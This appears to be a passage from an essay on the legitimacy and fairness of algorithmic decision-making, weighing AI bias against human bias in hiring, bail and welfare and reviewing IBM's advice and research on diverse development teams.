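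Danaher thinks a state that respects people as equals has to let them examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they don't need to understand every detail. A general idea of how a system works, such as knowing that a tax program looks for likely evaders, isn't enough. Someone might object that the programmers are the real rulers. Danaher answers that a system may become too complex even for them, and that rule by a small group of programmers would hardly be an improvement.

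Danaher's argument doesn't depend on inherited bias, since he would still worry about a completely unbiased system if nobody could understand it. He grants that careful designers might make algorithms less biased than officials, and he thinks rejecting algorithms altogether would mean giving up real benefits, such as catching more tax evaders.

Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to them and that critics need a different argument against rule by algorithm.

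The claim about rights fits the West Virginia case well. The secrecy was wrong because the woman had a right to a fair procedure, and she couldn't challenge a calculation that nobody would explain to her. The claim about obligations is more relevant to an AI that governs by itself. A city or an employer that relies on an AI's output still has all its obligations, and it can't avoid them by pointing out that the software has none.

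## Whether a biased system is worse than biased people

The strongest reply to the argument from inherited bias is that people are biased too. An employer that gives up a biased system will usually go back to biased people. If bias removed legitimacy, no human decision would be legitimate, because recruiters, judges and loan officers are all biased to some degree. But some human decisions clearly are legitimate, so bias alone can't make an AI-assisted decision illegitimate.

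According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, a medical journal wrote at the time that the British medical school's admissions program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. If that's right, women who applied were no worse off than when the selectors read every form themselves. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan says that whenever an algorithm turns out to be biased, we should worry even more about how people make such decisions.

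The reply that people are biased too shows that some bias is compatible with legitimacy, but not that any particular system is acceptable, since people would still be biased if the system were ten times worse.

### Three versions of the moral step

The argument's moral premise is that a decision is legitimate only if the procedure behind it is unbiased. This could mean that a decision is illegitimate if the procedure has any bias, only if it is more biased than the available alternative, or if someone hides its bias behind a claim of objectivity.

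If any bias makes a hiring decision illegitimate, almost the only legitimate way to hire is a lottery among all applicants, which would ignore skill even when hiring a surgeon. Someone could accept that all hiring is slightly illegitimate, but then the objection gives an employer no reason to prefer people to AI.

Comparing a biased system with the people it would replace is more useful than judging it alone. Suppose men and women are equally qualified and a firm's recruiters have a selection-rate ratio of 0.9. By this standard, the firm should not replace them with a system whose ratio is 0.6, but a firm whose recruiters have a ratio of 0.5 could use the same system because it would be an improvement. It seems wrong that a firm can justify using a biased system by employing prejudiced people.

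The best fix is to compare the system with the best alternative the firm could reasonably use, including other software and better-run interviews. If another vendor sells a model with a ratio of 0.95 at a similar price, the 0.6 system fails this test at both firms. The standard also rises as better tools appear. But this comparison tests fairness more than legitimacy, since the parks clerk who broke into the payments system might have been less biased than the benefits office and still had no authority to make its decisions.

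Hiding bias is a separate wrong from the bias itself, because it keeps people from finding out that they have something to complain about. This objection applies to a vendor that calls its scores objective without checking them, and to a manager who says he hires purely on merit while throwing away women's applications. It doesn't apply to a firm that openly announces that its software halves women's chances, though openness doesn't make that acceptable.

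The comparison with the best available alternative is the most defensible of these versions. If we use it, much of the dispute depends on evidence about how biased people and systems are, and how easily anyone can find that out.

### Testing software and testing people

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), Mullainathan compares two studies he worked on, the 2004 résumé experiment and the study of the health-cost program. For the résumé experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months inventing applicants, searching job advertisements every day, faxing applications and setting up voicemail boxes for the replies. They found that employers discriminated on average, but they could not tell whether any particular firm did.

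The researchers found the bias in the health program statistically. They could in effect run the program hundreds of thousands of times and compare its outputs for patients of different races. The bias was also easier to fix than bias in people, since training people to recognise their implicit biases has had a modest effect at best.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the legal argument that discrimination can be easier to detect in software than in people. People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. With software, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also look for the source of a gap between groups in a way that isn't possible with a human manager. If a model that predicts sales revenue recommends few women, the firm can retrain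 it on the same records to predict something else, such as how long employees stay, and see whether the gap shrinks.

Kleinberg and his co-authors think these benefits depend on safeguards. They want the law to require firms to store the training data and other components of a system so that others can examine them. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan adds that the United States would need a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, which it did not have in 2019.

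The case of pymetrics shows why outside access matters. The company scored job applicants on how they played short online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

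But people apply for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about one in ten had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. The average had obscured these gaps because other positions had smaller gaps or none. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built, and outsiders needed special access to its data to find the bias that remained.

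Part of the case for software is weaker when the software is a general-purpose language model. Kleinberg and his co-authors had in mind models trained for one task on a known set of records. An employer that screens résumés with a chatbot's underlying model usually can't inspect the text the model learned from, and nobody trained the model to predict success in that employer's jobs. The employer can still test it with altered résumés, but the audits found that the results can depend on how the task is worded.

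### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that software might decide better than people comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past New York City cases to predict what defendants would do if released. In a simulation, using the model's predictions could have let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

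About nine in ten people in the city's jails were African American or Hispanic, so these groups would have gained the most. A more accurate system can therefore help a disadvantaged group by jailing fewer people, even if it treats the group no more fairly than judges do.

But nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The model might rate a jailed man as low-risk even though the judge may have seen something missing from the man's file, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. Released defendants who looked similar on paper may have been safer than he was.

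The researchers got around part of this problem by comparing judges who differ in strictness and who get cases more or less at random. Imagine that a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar cases. The lenient one releases 900 people and the strict one 800. The model picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and "jails" them too, which leaves 800. Court records show how all of those 800 behaved, so the researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 800 without guessing. If fewer of the model's 800 missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge.

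This comparison can only test the effect of jailing more people than a lenient judge did. The 42% figure also involves releasing people whom judges jailed, so it requires an assumption about how those people would have behaved if released. It also comes from a simulation on past cases, not from an experiment in which courts used the model.

Later work supports a narrower conclusion. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is good evidence that some judges could do better, but it doesn't show that a model should replace all of them. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle whether a court may jail someone for something they haven't done yet.

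### Recruiters and AI compared

Direct comparisons of human and AI bias in hiring are rare. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports one from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has also given them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can ignore.

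Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. When recruiters ignored the AI's list and did their own searches, the ratio was 0.813. If Jobindex had contacted the same number of people from the top of the list, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for more candidates did best, at 0.854, though that result concerns how people and systems work together.

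The recruiters decided when to ignore the list, so the human and AI figures cover somewhat different jobs. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because the AI's ratio was nearly the same, 0.710, for the jobs where recruiters looked at its list. The ratios also count everyone in the database, qualified or not, so some of the shortfall may arise because men and women work in different fields, but that would affect recruiters and AI alike.

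Recruiters could see candidates' names and photos until September 2021, when Jobindex hid them. The most likely reason for the AI's lower ratio is that, as Kaya and Bogers suspect, it picked up biases from before this change, because it learned from candidates' responses to recruiters' earlier messages. If so, the model still reflected some of the recruiters' old habits after the new rules had changed their behavior. Nobody retrained it during the 27 months of the study.

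Language models have often favored women in hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, but recommended paying her less, in some cases around 89 cents for each dollar offered to him. Such a model is fairer to women in hiring than a manager biased against them, but possibly no better in setting pay.

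The comparison by race is just as mixed. In tests by Gao and colleagues, some models had a smaller racial gap than human employers and others had a larger one, so whether AI is less biased than people depends on the model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* calls it unclear whether AI is more equitable than people, although 47% of Americans expect it to be better at treating all applicants the same way.

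### One person's judgement or a whole institution

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that these comparisons often use the wrong baseline. They reject the argument that software needs no special scrutiny because human minds are black boxes too. Organisations seldom leave important decisions about hiring, credit or admissions to one person's intuition. They have rules, several people with defined roles, and ways to challenge a mistake, partly because individuals are biased and can't reliably explain themselves.

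A system can make fewer mistakes than individual decision-makers and still be worse than the institution they work in. For example, a bank's loan officers might wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 good applicants. A manager reviews the refusals and applicants can point out errors in their files, so the bank reverses 6 of the 10. The bank then replaces the whole procedure with a model that wrongly refuses 7. The model makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers did, but the bank now turns away 7 good applicants instead of 4.

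This objection seems right about banks and government offices that have such protections in practice, but it is weaker where the protections are written down and not followed. Barocas and his co-authors admit that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals, and more dehumanising. Many employers have never given rejected applicants reasons or a way to appeal. The positions in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for a committee to read carefully. Without the software, the employer might have read the first 200 or rejected everyone without a degree from a famous university.

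An organisation can also keep its old protections when it buys a new system. In the bank's case, the manager could review the model's refusals too. Barocas and his co-authors think this is often possible but that organisations resist it because the protections reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

### When every employer uses the same system

Software can also spread a single mistake more widely than a person can. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman distinguish two senses in which a decision can be arbitrary. It may be inconsistent, as when two similar applicants get different answers because they saw different recruiters, or it may be unreasoned, like the coach's rule about sneakers, even if he applies it consistently.

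Creel and Hellman argue that a single decision made without good reasons doesn't usually wrong anyone. If one manager interviews only people who enjoy puns, everyone else can apply elsewhere. They think the wrong arises when many employers use the same system and it rejects the same people everywhere. Barocas and his co-authors disagree, because they think respect for a person requires good reasons for any decision that matters greatly to them, whether or not there are other employers.

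When employers share a system, a qualified applicant can be much more likely to be rejected by all of them. Suppose ten employers each mistakenly reject a qualified applicant half the time. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 2 if they all use one system that gives her the same answer every time.

Now take 1,024 qualified applicants who each apply to all ten employers.

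| | Wrongful rejections | Rejected by all ten | Accepted by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent employers | 5,120 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten employers with one system | 5,120 | 512 | 512 |

These are expected averages. Both rows have the same number of mistakes and the same error rate for each employer, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find no difference. The shared system could also make mistakes equally often in every racial group and still shut half of the qualified applicants out of all ten jobs.

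Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found that the models rejected 4% from all ten. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent, only about 1 person in 6,000 would have been rejected all ten times. Part of the difference arises because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Pymetrics also reused the results of the games for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in later applications.

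Good decisions would also overlap somewhat, because ten careful employers should all reject a person who can't do the work. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the field experiment on human employers that Gao and colleagues used as a template. In that experiment, the pattern of rejections was very close to what independent decisions would produce. But researchers wrote those applications, and invented applicants probably differ less in ability than real ones, so the comparison may exaggerate how much of the overlap comes from the software.

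In a simulation where every applicant applied to every position, at least one model recommended each of them. But applicants would have needed to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Someone with little money or time may give up well before that. Most people in the data applied for only one position, so few came close to 25.

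*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a good reply to the worry about exclusion. If ten firms rank twenty applicants in the same order and each has one vacancy, they can't all hire the top applicant. The first firm hires her, the next hires the second on the list, and so on. Ten people get jobs, just as they would if each firm had its own ranking. A shared system may therefore change who is left without a job, but not how many people are.

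This works when firms keep going down the list until they fill their vacancies, but less well if they stop at a cut-off and advertise again. It also matters who is left out. When firms rank applicants separately, a good applicant whom one firm underrates may be another's favourite, but a shared ranking puts her near the bottom everywhere, and will do so again the next time she looks for work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* accepts that this would be especially troubling if it happened more often to people of one race or sex. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion across employers.

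A prejudiced manager may be more biased than any of these systems, but he fills only his own vacancies. Even the fairest model on the market could worsen some applicants' prospects if every firm bought it. An employer that asks only whether a system is less biased than its own recruiters therefore overlooks the effect of many firms using the same system.

### Data that record an injustice

Another objection, from Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), applies even to accurate systems that only one employer uses. Hellman distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. Sometimes it makes the data wrong, as when sexist managers give poor performance reviews to women who do good work, and better data would fix the problem. In other cases, such as when borrowers earn less because employers discriminate against them, the data are accurate but record the results of injustice, so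 more accurate data won't help.

One of Hellman's examples is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that cares only about accurate prices will charge her more. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, but it uses the abuse as a reason to charge her extra, adding a financial harm to the physical one. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice, which means acting on a past injustice, or on its immediate effects, in a way that makes the victim's situation worse.

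The immediate effects are what usually matter in hiring. In Hellman's example, Aliyah went to an underfunded school and lacks skills that employers want. An employer who turns her down is responding to her skills and may know nothing about her school. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, because it decides which skills to require and how much weight to give them.

For Hellman, the risk of compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it, so she does not conclude that the employer must hire Aliyah. If the job is surgery, patients' safety easily outweighs that risk. But if it is warehouse work that she could learn in a fortnight, training her costs little, and it is hard to see what would justify rejecting her for lacking skills she never had a chance to acquire. Most jobs lie between these, and Hellman's principle doesn't settle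 how much an employer must spend.

The principle applies equally to people. A manager who reads Aliyah's application and rejects her for the same reason compounds the same injustice. Hellman's concern is that AI will lead organisations to base more decisions on more data, and so to act on the effects of past injustice more often. Using different data may not help. In another of her examples, a lender knows that discrimination has lowered Black applicants' salaries, so it replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can make it harder to pay bills on time or stay healthy, so the new model may still penalise these applicants for the effects of the same discrimination.

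## IBM's advice on diverse teams, and what such teams change

If AI systems inherit some of their bias from their makers, more diverse teams might build less biased systems. An employer that wants the least biased system it can reasonably get might therefore ask who built each option. IBM is one of the best-known companies to recommend diverse teams. The idea is sensible, but researchers have mostly studied how such teams work and have rarely measured whether their systems treat people any better.

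### What IBM recommends

IBM's handbook *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* advises designers and developers to build teams whose members differ in age, ethnicity, gender, educational discipline and cultural perspective, because such teams bring in a wider range of experience.

Besides building diverse teams, IBM tells developers to collect data that represent a diverse population, trace any bias in the data to its origin, and hold team reviews to catch unintentional biases such as stereotyping. It also tells them to test early and often, and to give users a way to report problems the team missed. Even so, IBM says that bias "can never be fully eliminated". Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, says in *Diverse Team* that building a diverse project team "can effectively eliminate bias", a claim that goes well beyond the research on teams.

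IBM illustrates its advice with a hotel chain that wants a voice assistant in its rooms. The team building it interviews guests about what they want and consults linguists about languages and local customs. It assures the hotel's managers that it won't use data on guests' race or gender to market to some groups or exclude others. It then builds a version with the hotel's guest records and finds that the records have made the assistant biased, so it discards that version and trains a new one on a larger and more varied collection.

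IBM doesn't describe who is on this team or suggest that anyone's background helped reveal the bias. The team found the problem by analysing the data and fixed it with better data, which a team of people with similar backgrounds could also have done. So the example supports IBM's advice about data and testing more than its advice about people. The stakes are also low because guests who dislike the assistant can turn it off, an option job applicants don't have with the software that screens them.

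IBM adds on its design website that AI can "shed light on the existing biases we hold as humans". This fits Mullainathan's argument that software is easier to test than people. If a model trained on a firm's old decisions marks down women, its scores may reveal a pattern that nobody at the firm had measured. But the model's bias doesn't prove that the firm's recruiters were prejudiced, because it could also come from a shortage of women in the records or a poor choice of what the model was trained to predict.

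Many companies agree with IBM that diverse teams are important but do not have them. *AI ethics in action*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports a 2021 survey of 1,200 executives in 22 countries. Executives at 68% of organisations agreed that a diverse and inclusive workforce is important for reducing bias in AI, yet women made up 33% of the organisations' workforces and only 6% of their AI teams. Businesses with the smallest gap between those two shares earned a somewhat higher return on their AI projects. However, well-run companies could simply do better at both gender balance and returns, and financial return does not measure fairness.

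IBM's more recent advice focuses instead on what companies call governance. *What is AI ethics?* (Clark and Kosinski, 2021), an introduction that IBM updated on 20 April 2026, recommends defining people's responsibilities, training them, documenting design decisions, and monitoring and auditing systems in use. It also recommends an ethics board. IBM's own Responsible Technology Board, which reviews and decides on AI ethics policies, consists of "diverse leaders from across the business". Clark and Kosinski do not discuss who should be on a development team.

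This omission doesn't show that IBM has changed its mind, since a general introduction has less reason to discuss staffing than a handbook for developers. But the introduction looks for diversity in the people who review a system instead of the people who build it. A board of senior managers can probably stop a product more easily than an engineer can. But everyone on such a board works for the company, and they may never have been subject to its systems' decisions.

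### The Justice Department settlement

Ten days before that update, IBM agreed to pay the US government $17,077,043 over its own diversity practices. Federal contractors must certify that they hire and treat people without regard to race, colour, national origin or sex. The government accused IBM of breaking this promise and thereby violating the False Claims Act, a civil anti-fraud law.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination Through Illegal DEI*, the government alleged that IBM used a "diversity modifier" that tied bonuses to demographic targets, and that it altered interview criteria by using "diverse interview slates". It also alleged that business units had race and sex goals, and that IBM restricted some training and mentoring by race or sex.

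The department states that these are allegations only and that there has been no finding of liability. Singh and Ward's *IBM to pay $17 million to settle US government probe over DEI* reports that IBM denied breaking the law. Under the agreement, IBM admits no liability and the government does not concede that its claims were unfounded. IBM had also ended or changed various programmes. HR Brew's *IBM agrees to pay $17 million to settle first False Claims Act* (2026) reports that the company appeared to abandon decades of diversity work around May 2025, when the investigation began.

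The settlement concerns how IBM treated employees and applicants. It contains no evidence about whether diverse teams build fairer software, so it has no bearing on whether the design advice is sound. Even if we knew whether the allegations were true, we still wouldn't know whether such teams notice more problems than other teams.

The law limits how a company can act on the advice. A US federal contractor can't reserve a place on its AI team for a woman or a member of a particular ethnic group, because it has certified that it will ignore sex and ethnicity. It can still mix educational disciplines, which are not protected traits, and ask outsiders to test its systems. Deloitte is in the same position as IBM. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $21.5 million under the same enforcement programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment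 Discrimination Violations* (2026).

### Noticing problems and making different errors

A diverse team could reduce bias because one member notices something the others would miss. For example, the screening model misreads foreign nursing certificates because its training data included so few of them. Suppose an engineer who qualified at home has a 10% chance of realising this during development, and one who qualified abroad has a 60% chance. If five engineers who qualified at home think independently, the chance that all of them miss the problem is 0.9^5, or 59%. Replacing one of them with an engineer who qualified abroad lowers it to 0.9^4 × 0.4, or 26%.

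Only one person has to notice a bias, as long as the others listen. But that person's knowledge helps only with some biases. The engineer who understands foreign certificates may be no better than her colleagues at spotting a bias against disabled people or a dialect.

A varied team could also help because its members make different errors, which partly cancel out in their combined work. Suppose two engineers separately build models that predict applicants' scores on a skills test, and the employer averages the two predictions. Both models underrate foreign-trained applicants by *b* points on average. Each prediction also contains a random error that averages zero and has variance σ² (its average squared size). The correlation between the two models' random errors is ρ, which is 1 if the errors always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

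Averaging leaves the shared bias at *b*, because the average of two underestimates of *b* points is still *b* points. But it shrinks the random part. The variance of the average is (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4, which simplifies to σ²(1+ρ)/2. The expected squared error of the averaged prediction is therefore:

b² + σ²(1+ρ)/2

The table shows what happens when *b* is 2 and σ² is 9.

| Prediction | Shared bias | Expected squared error |
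|---|---|---|
| One model | 2 | 13.0 |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.8 | 2 | 12.1 |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.2 | 2 | 9.4 |
| Average of two, ρ = 0 | 2 | 8.5 |

Averaging two engineers' models helps much more when the engineers make different errors than when they think alike. But foreign-trained applicants lose 2 points in every row. Even averaging a huge number of models with unrelated random errors would not bring the expected squared error below 4, the square of the shared bias.

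Greater accuracy can even hurt some of these applicants. Suppose the random errors follow a bell curve and a foreign-trained applicant deserves a score 1 point above the cut-off. The bias lowers her expected score to 1 point below it, so she passes only if a random error raises her score enough. Her chance of passing falls from 36% when ρ is 0.8 to 33% when ρ is 0.2, because large errors become less likely. For an applicant who deserves a score 6 points above the cut-off, the chance rises from 92% to 96%.

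Averaging two models reduces bias if they are biased in different ways. If one underrates foreign-trained applicants by 2 points and the other overrates them by 2, the biases cancel. If one underrates them by 2 points and the other is unbiased, the average underrates them by 1. When ρ is 0.2, that average has an expected squared error of 6.4, compared with 9 for the unbiased model alone. The employer then has to choose between the average, which is more accurate, and the unbiased model, which is fairer.

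According to Sumability's *IBM Calls for More Diverse AI Teams to Build Fairer, Safer Models*, a summary of an IBM article, the "diversity prediction theorem" shows that diverse perspectives lead to more accurate models. Under the theorem, for any set of predictions, the squared error of the group's average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. But "diversity" here means only that the predictions differ, and it takes an experiment to find out whether engineers of different sexes or ethnic groups make different predictions.

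### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) report such an experiment. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict how well people do at maths from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in its training data, about 8.2 million predictions in all.

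Those 20,000 people had taken a standardised maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. They also had the programs rate pairs of candidates who were identical except for sex. This let them test for bias without relying on anyone's opinion of who was good at maths.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. In the biased training data, some kinds of people were more likely to appear than others, as often happens in practice.

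| Training data | Extra help | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sample | None | Served as the comparison group |
| Representative sample | None | Less biased predictions |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly through less random error, not less bias |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample | Less bias if engineers understood the guide, but most didn't follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

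Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who spent more hours on their programs and responded more to incentives when they had good data.

Who the engineers were mattered much less for bias. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. They also found no evidence that programs were less biased when the engineers showed less bias on a psychological test of how strongly people associate men with careers.

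But the engineers' errors did resemble those of people like themselves, particularly people of the same sex. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's, because the information they combined was equally useful but overlapped less. In the formula, a mixed pair had a lower ρ but no lower *b*.

VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, blurred this distinction by suggesting that white men wrote the most biased programs. According to the article, individual engineers were all more or less equally biased, but men were more likely to make the same errors as one another.

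The experiment is the strongest test of IBM's advice so far, because the researchers could measure the finished programs against the truth. But it does not rule out that varied teams help. Only around 20 of the engineers, about 5%, were Black or Latino, so the study could easily have missed a difference between them and the rest. The engineers also worked alone, with no colleague to point out mistakes, and the "teams" were averages the researchers calculated afterwards. And because the researchers handed out the data, an engineer who noticed that some people were missing could not collect more. The experiment was therefore a much better test of the benefit of averaging different errors than of the benefit of having team members who notice problems.

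### Later studies of teams

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), by de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, draws on interviews with 25 people on four AI projects at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign-language translator and a facial-recognition system for a cosmetics company.

The researchers identified six ways the staff thought diversity helped. It exposed hidden assumptions, encouraged empathy with users, drew attention to systemic discrimination, made decisions more inclusive, combined different kinds of expertise and acted as a general safeguard. One interviewee described how having a deaf colleague led a team to rethink its product's design, instead of treating accessibility as an afterthought. Another described how a team added people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, to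 a dataset because standard models had failed to represent them.

These accounts make it plausible that diverse teams notice more, and show how that can lead to better data. But the researchers did not measure bias in any of the four products or compare the teams with uniform ones. A team without a deaf member might have learned the same things by interviewing deaf users.

The interviewees also had reasons to be positive. The researchers knew who they were and asked them how diversity affects bias, and most people in the industry would feel they ought to praise diversity. Nobody reported conflict in their team, though de Souza Santos and colleagues cite other research that found tension and communication problems in diverse teams. In an IBM paper, *The role of AI in mitigating bias to enhance diversity and inclusion*, Zhang, Feinzig and colleagues write that people with different backgrounds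 bring different knowledge, but that their differences can also increase conflict.

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment comparing diverse pairs with uniform ones. They put 54 software-engineering students into random pairs and asked them to plan an AI system for approving loans. Each pair rated 24 possible features from 1 (do not build) to 4 (top priority). Eight features would make the system fairer, eight were neutral, and eight could make it less fair, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods.

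In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 neither did. The researchers counted how many times, out of a possible 16, each pair gave top priority to a fair feature or rejected a risky one. The first group averaged 6.92 and the second 6.50. This gap is so small that it would have disappeared if a single pair in the second group had made six more such choices.

The LGBTQ-diverse pairs also did better on only one of the score's two parts. They rejected more of the risky features, 5.23 against 4.29, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, 1.69 against 2.21. Magalhães and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to harm. They may be right, but the differences could also be due to chance. They did not run a significance test because the sample was too small, and they chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after collecting the students'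 details, because that trait happened to divide the pairs into groups of similar size. The study is a reasonable pilot, but it doesn't establish the claim in its title.

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists a homogeneous team among the warning signs that a project may produce a biased system. A warning sign can be worth checking even if it is often wrong. But to find out whether diverse teams build fairer systems, researchers would have to randomly assign engineers to diverse or homogeneous teams, let each team work together and gather its own data, and compare the resulting systems. None of the studies described here did all of this.

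### What a varied team cannot supply

A team that notices a problem may still lack the records to fix it. An engineer can point out that the training data include almost no nurses from Manila, but she can't tell from her own experience how well each of those nurses would do the job. Chen argues in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that unfairness caused by samples that are too small, or by relevant facts that nobody measured, should be fixed by collecting more data. But an employer has no records of how the people it rejected would have performed.

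A person's identity also doesn't determine her opinions. An engineer who struggled to have her foreign qualification recognised may want the model to treat others more generously, or she may think everyone should meet the standard she met. Two women can disagree about whether fairness requires ignoring an applicant's sex. If a team needs knowledge of foreign certificates, the company would do better to look for it directly, for instance by hiring someone who has spent years checking them, wherever that person comes from.

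Zowghi and da Rimini (2023), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that data science teams be as diverse as the populations their systems affect. A small team can't meet this standard. If 2% of applicants trained abroad, a team of eight people drawn at random from the same population has only a 15% chance of including anyone who did. Applicants also differ in many other ways, so no team can include everyone.

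Team members may also lack the power to act on what they notice. If a vendor's engineers warn that a cut-off of 4 will exclude most foreign-trained nurses, the employer can still set it at 4. IBM reminds developers that they may not control how a client uses their tool. Engineers usually don't make the final decision inside their own company either. In the 2021 survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, 80% of respondents said the main champion of AI ethics was a non-technical executive, up from 15% in 2018. A varied team can only help if such executives are willing to delay or cancel a product on its advice.

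Finally, diversity doesn't by itself make a team's decisions more legitimate. If the vendor of the city's benefits program sets the cut-off for suspending payments, a diverse team may choose it more wisely than a uniform one, but it has no more of a mandate from voters. Even a former claimant on the team can't provide that mandate, because other claimants never asked her to decide for them. Any authority she has comes from the vendor's contract with the city.

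### Participation by the people affected

A defender of IBM's advice can accept all these limits. IBM presents varied teams as one measure among several, and its handbook also calls for better data, tests and feedback from users. A team member who notices a gap in the records can persuade the company to fill it, as seems to have happened with the vitiligo dataset. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its engineers couldn't ask for more data. A company that can legally recruit from a wider range of people also loses little by trying.

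This seems a fair defence of varied teams as a way to find problems, but it doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy. To answer that, defenders also propose involving the people affected by the decisions. Zowghi and da Rimini warn that diverse team members should not stand in for the groups a system affects, whose members have different views and experiences. They want developers to ask those groups why a project should happen at all, whom it is for and who should build it. An engineer whose job is to deliver the system is badly placed to ask whether it should exist.

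They also recommend consulting people throughout a system's life. Users should have safe, anonymous ways to report harm, and developers should watch for new groups of users whom the system may treat differently. For example, a medical system trained on data from patients in large city hospitals may work poorly in a small rural hospital, and its staff will probably notice first.

In the benefits office, claimants could point out things that even a diverse team of engineers might not know. One might explain that if the city suspends a payment in the last week of the month, she will miss the rent, even if the city restores the payment ten days later. The city could then keep paying while it checks a claim. This would greatly reduce the harm a biased risk score could do, although the score itself would be just as biased.

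How much such participation adds to the city's right to decide depends on how much power the claimants have. If officials listen and then do as they like, the claimants have supplied information but gained no power. If the council promises not to run the program without the approval of a claimants' panel, the claimants have real influence over a decision that affects them. That would at least partly meet Danaher's demand that people be able to take part in decisions and understand them.

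But a panel of twelve claimants can't consent for thousands of others, and those with time to attend meetings may be the ones who least fear losing a payment. The city could reduce these problems by choosing members by lot, paying them, and letting other claimants see and challenge the panel's decisions. The elected council would still have to answer for the result.

Participation is harder to arrange in private hiring because an employer doesn't know who will apply for a job next year, whereas a city knows who receives housing benefit. A vendor may also sell the same system to hundreds of employers in different fields. Employers and vendors can test the system with volunteers or consult unions and disability groups, who may spot problems that the engineers missed. But most of the applicants the system rejects won't have been consulted.

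## Correcting bias by statistical means

A team that finds bias in its system can try to correct it statistically, by changing the training data, the training procedure or the outputs until different groups get more similar results. IBM has published free software for this, called AI Fairness 360. Its methods can narrow a measured gap between groups, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. But somebody has to choose which gap to measure, and narrowing one can widen another.

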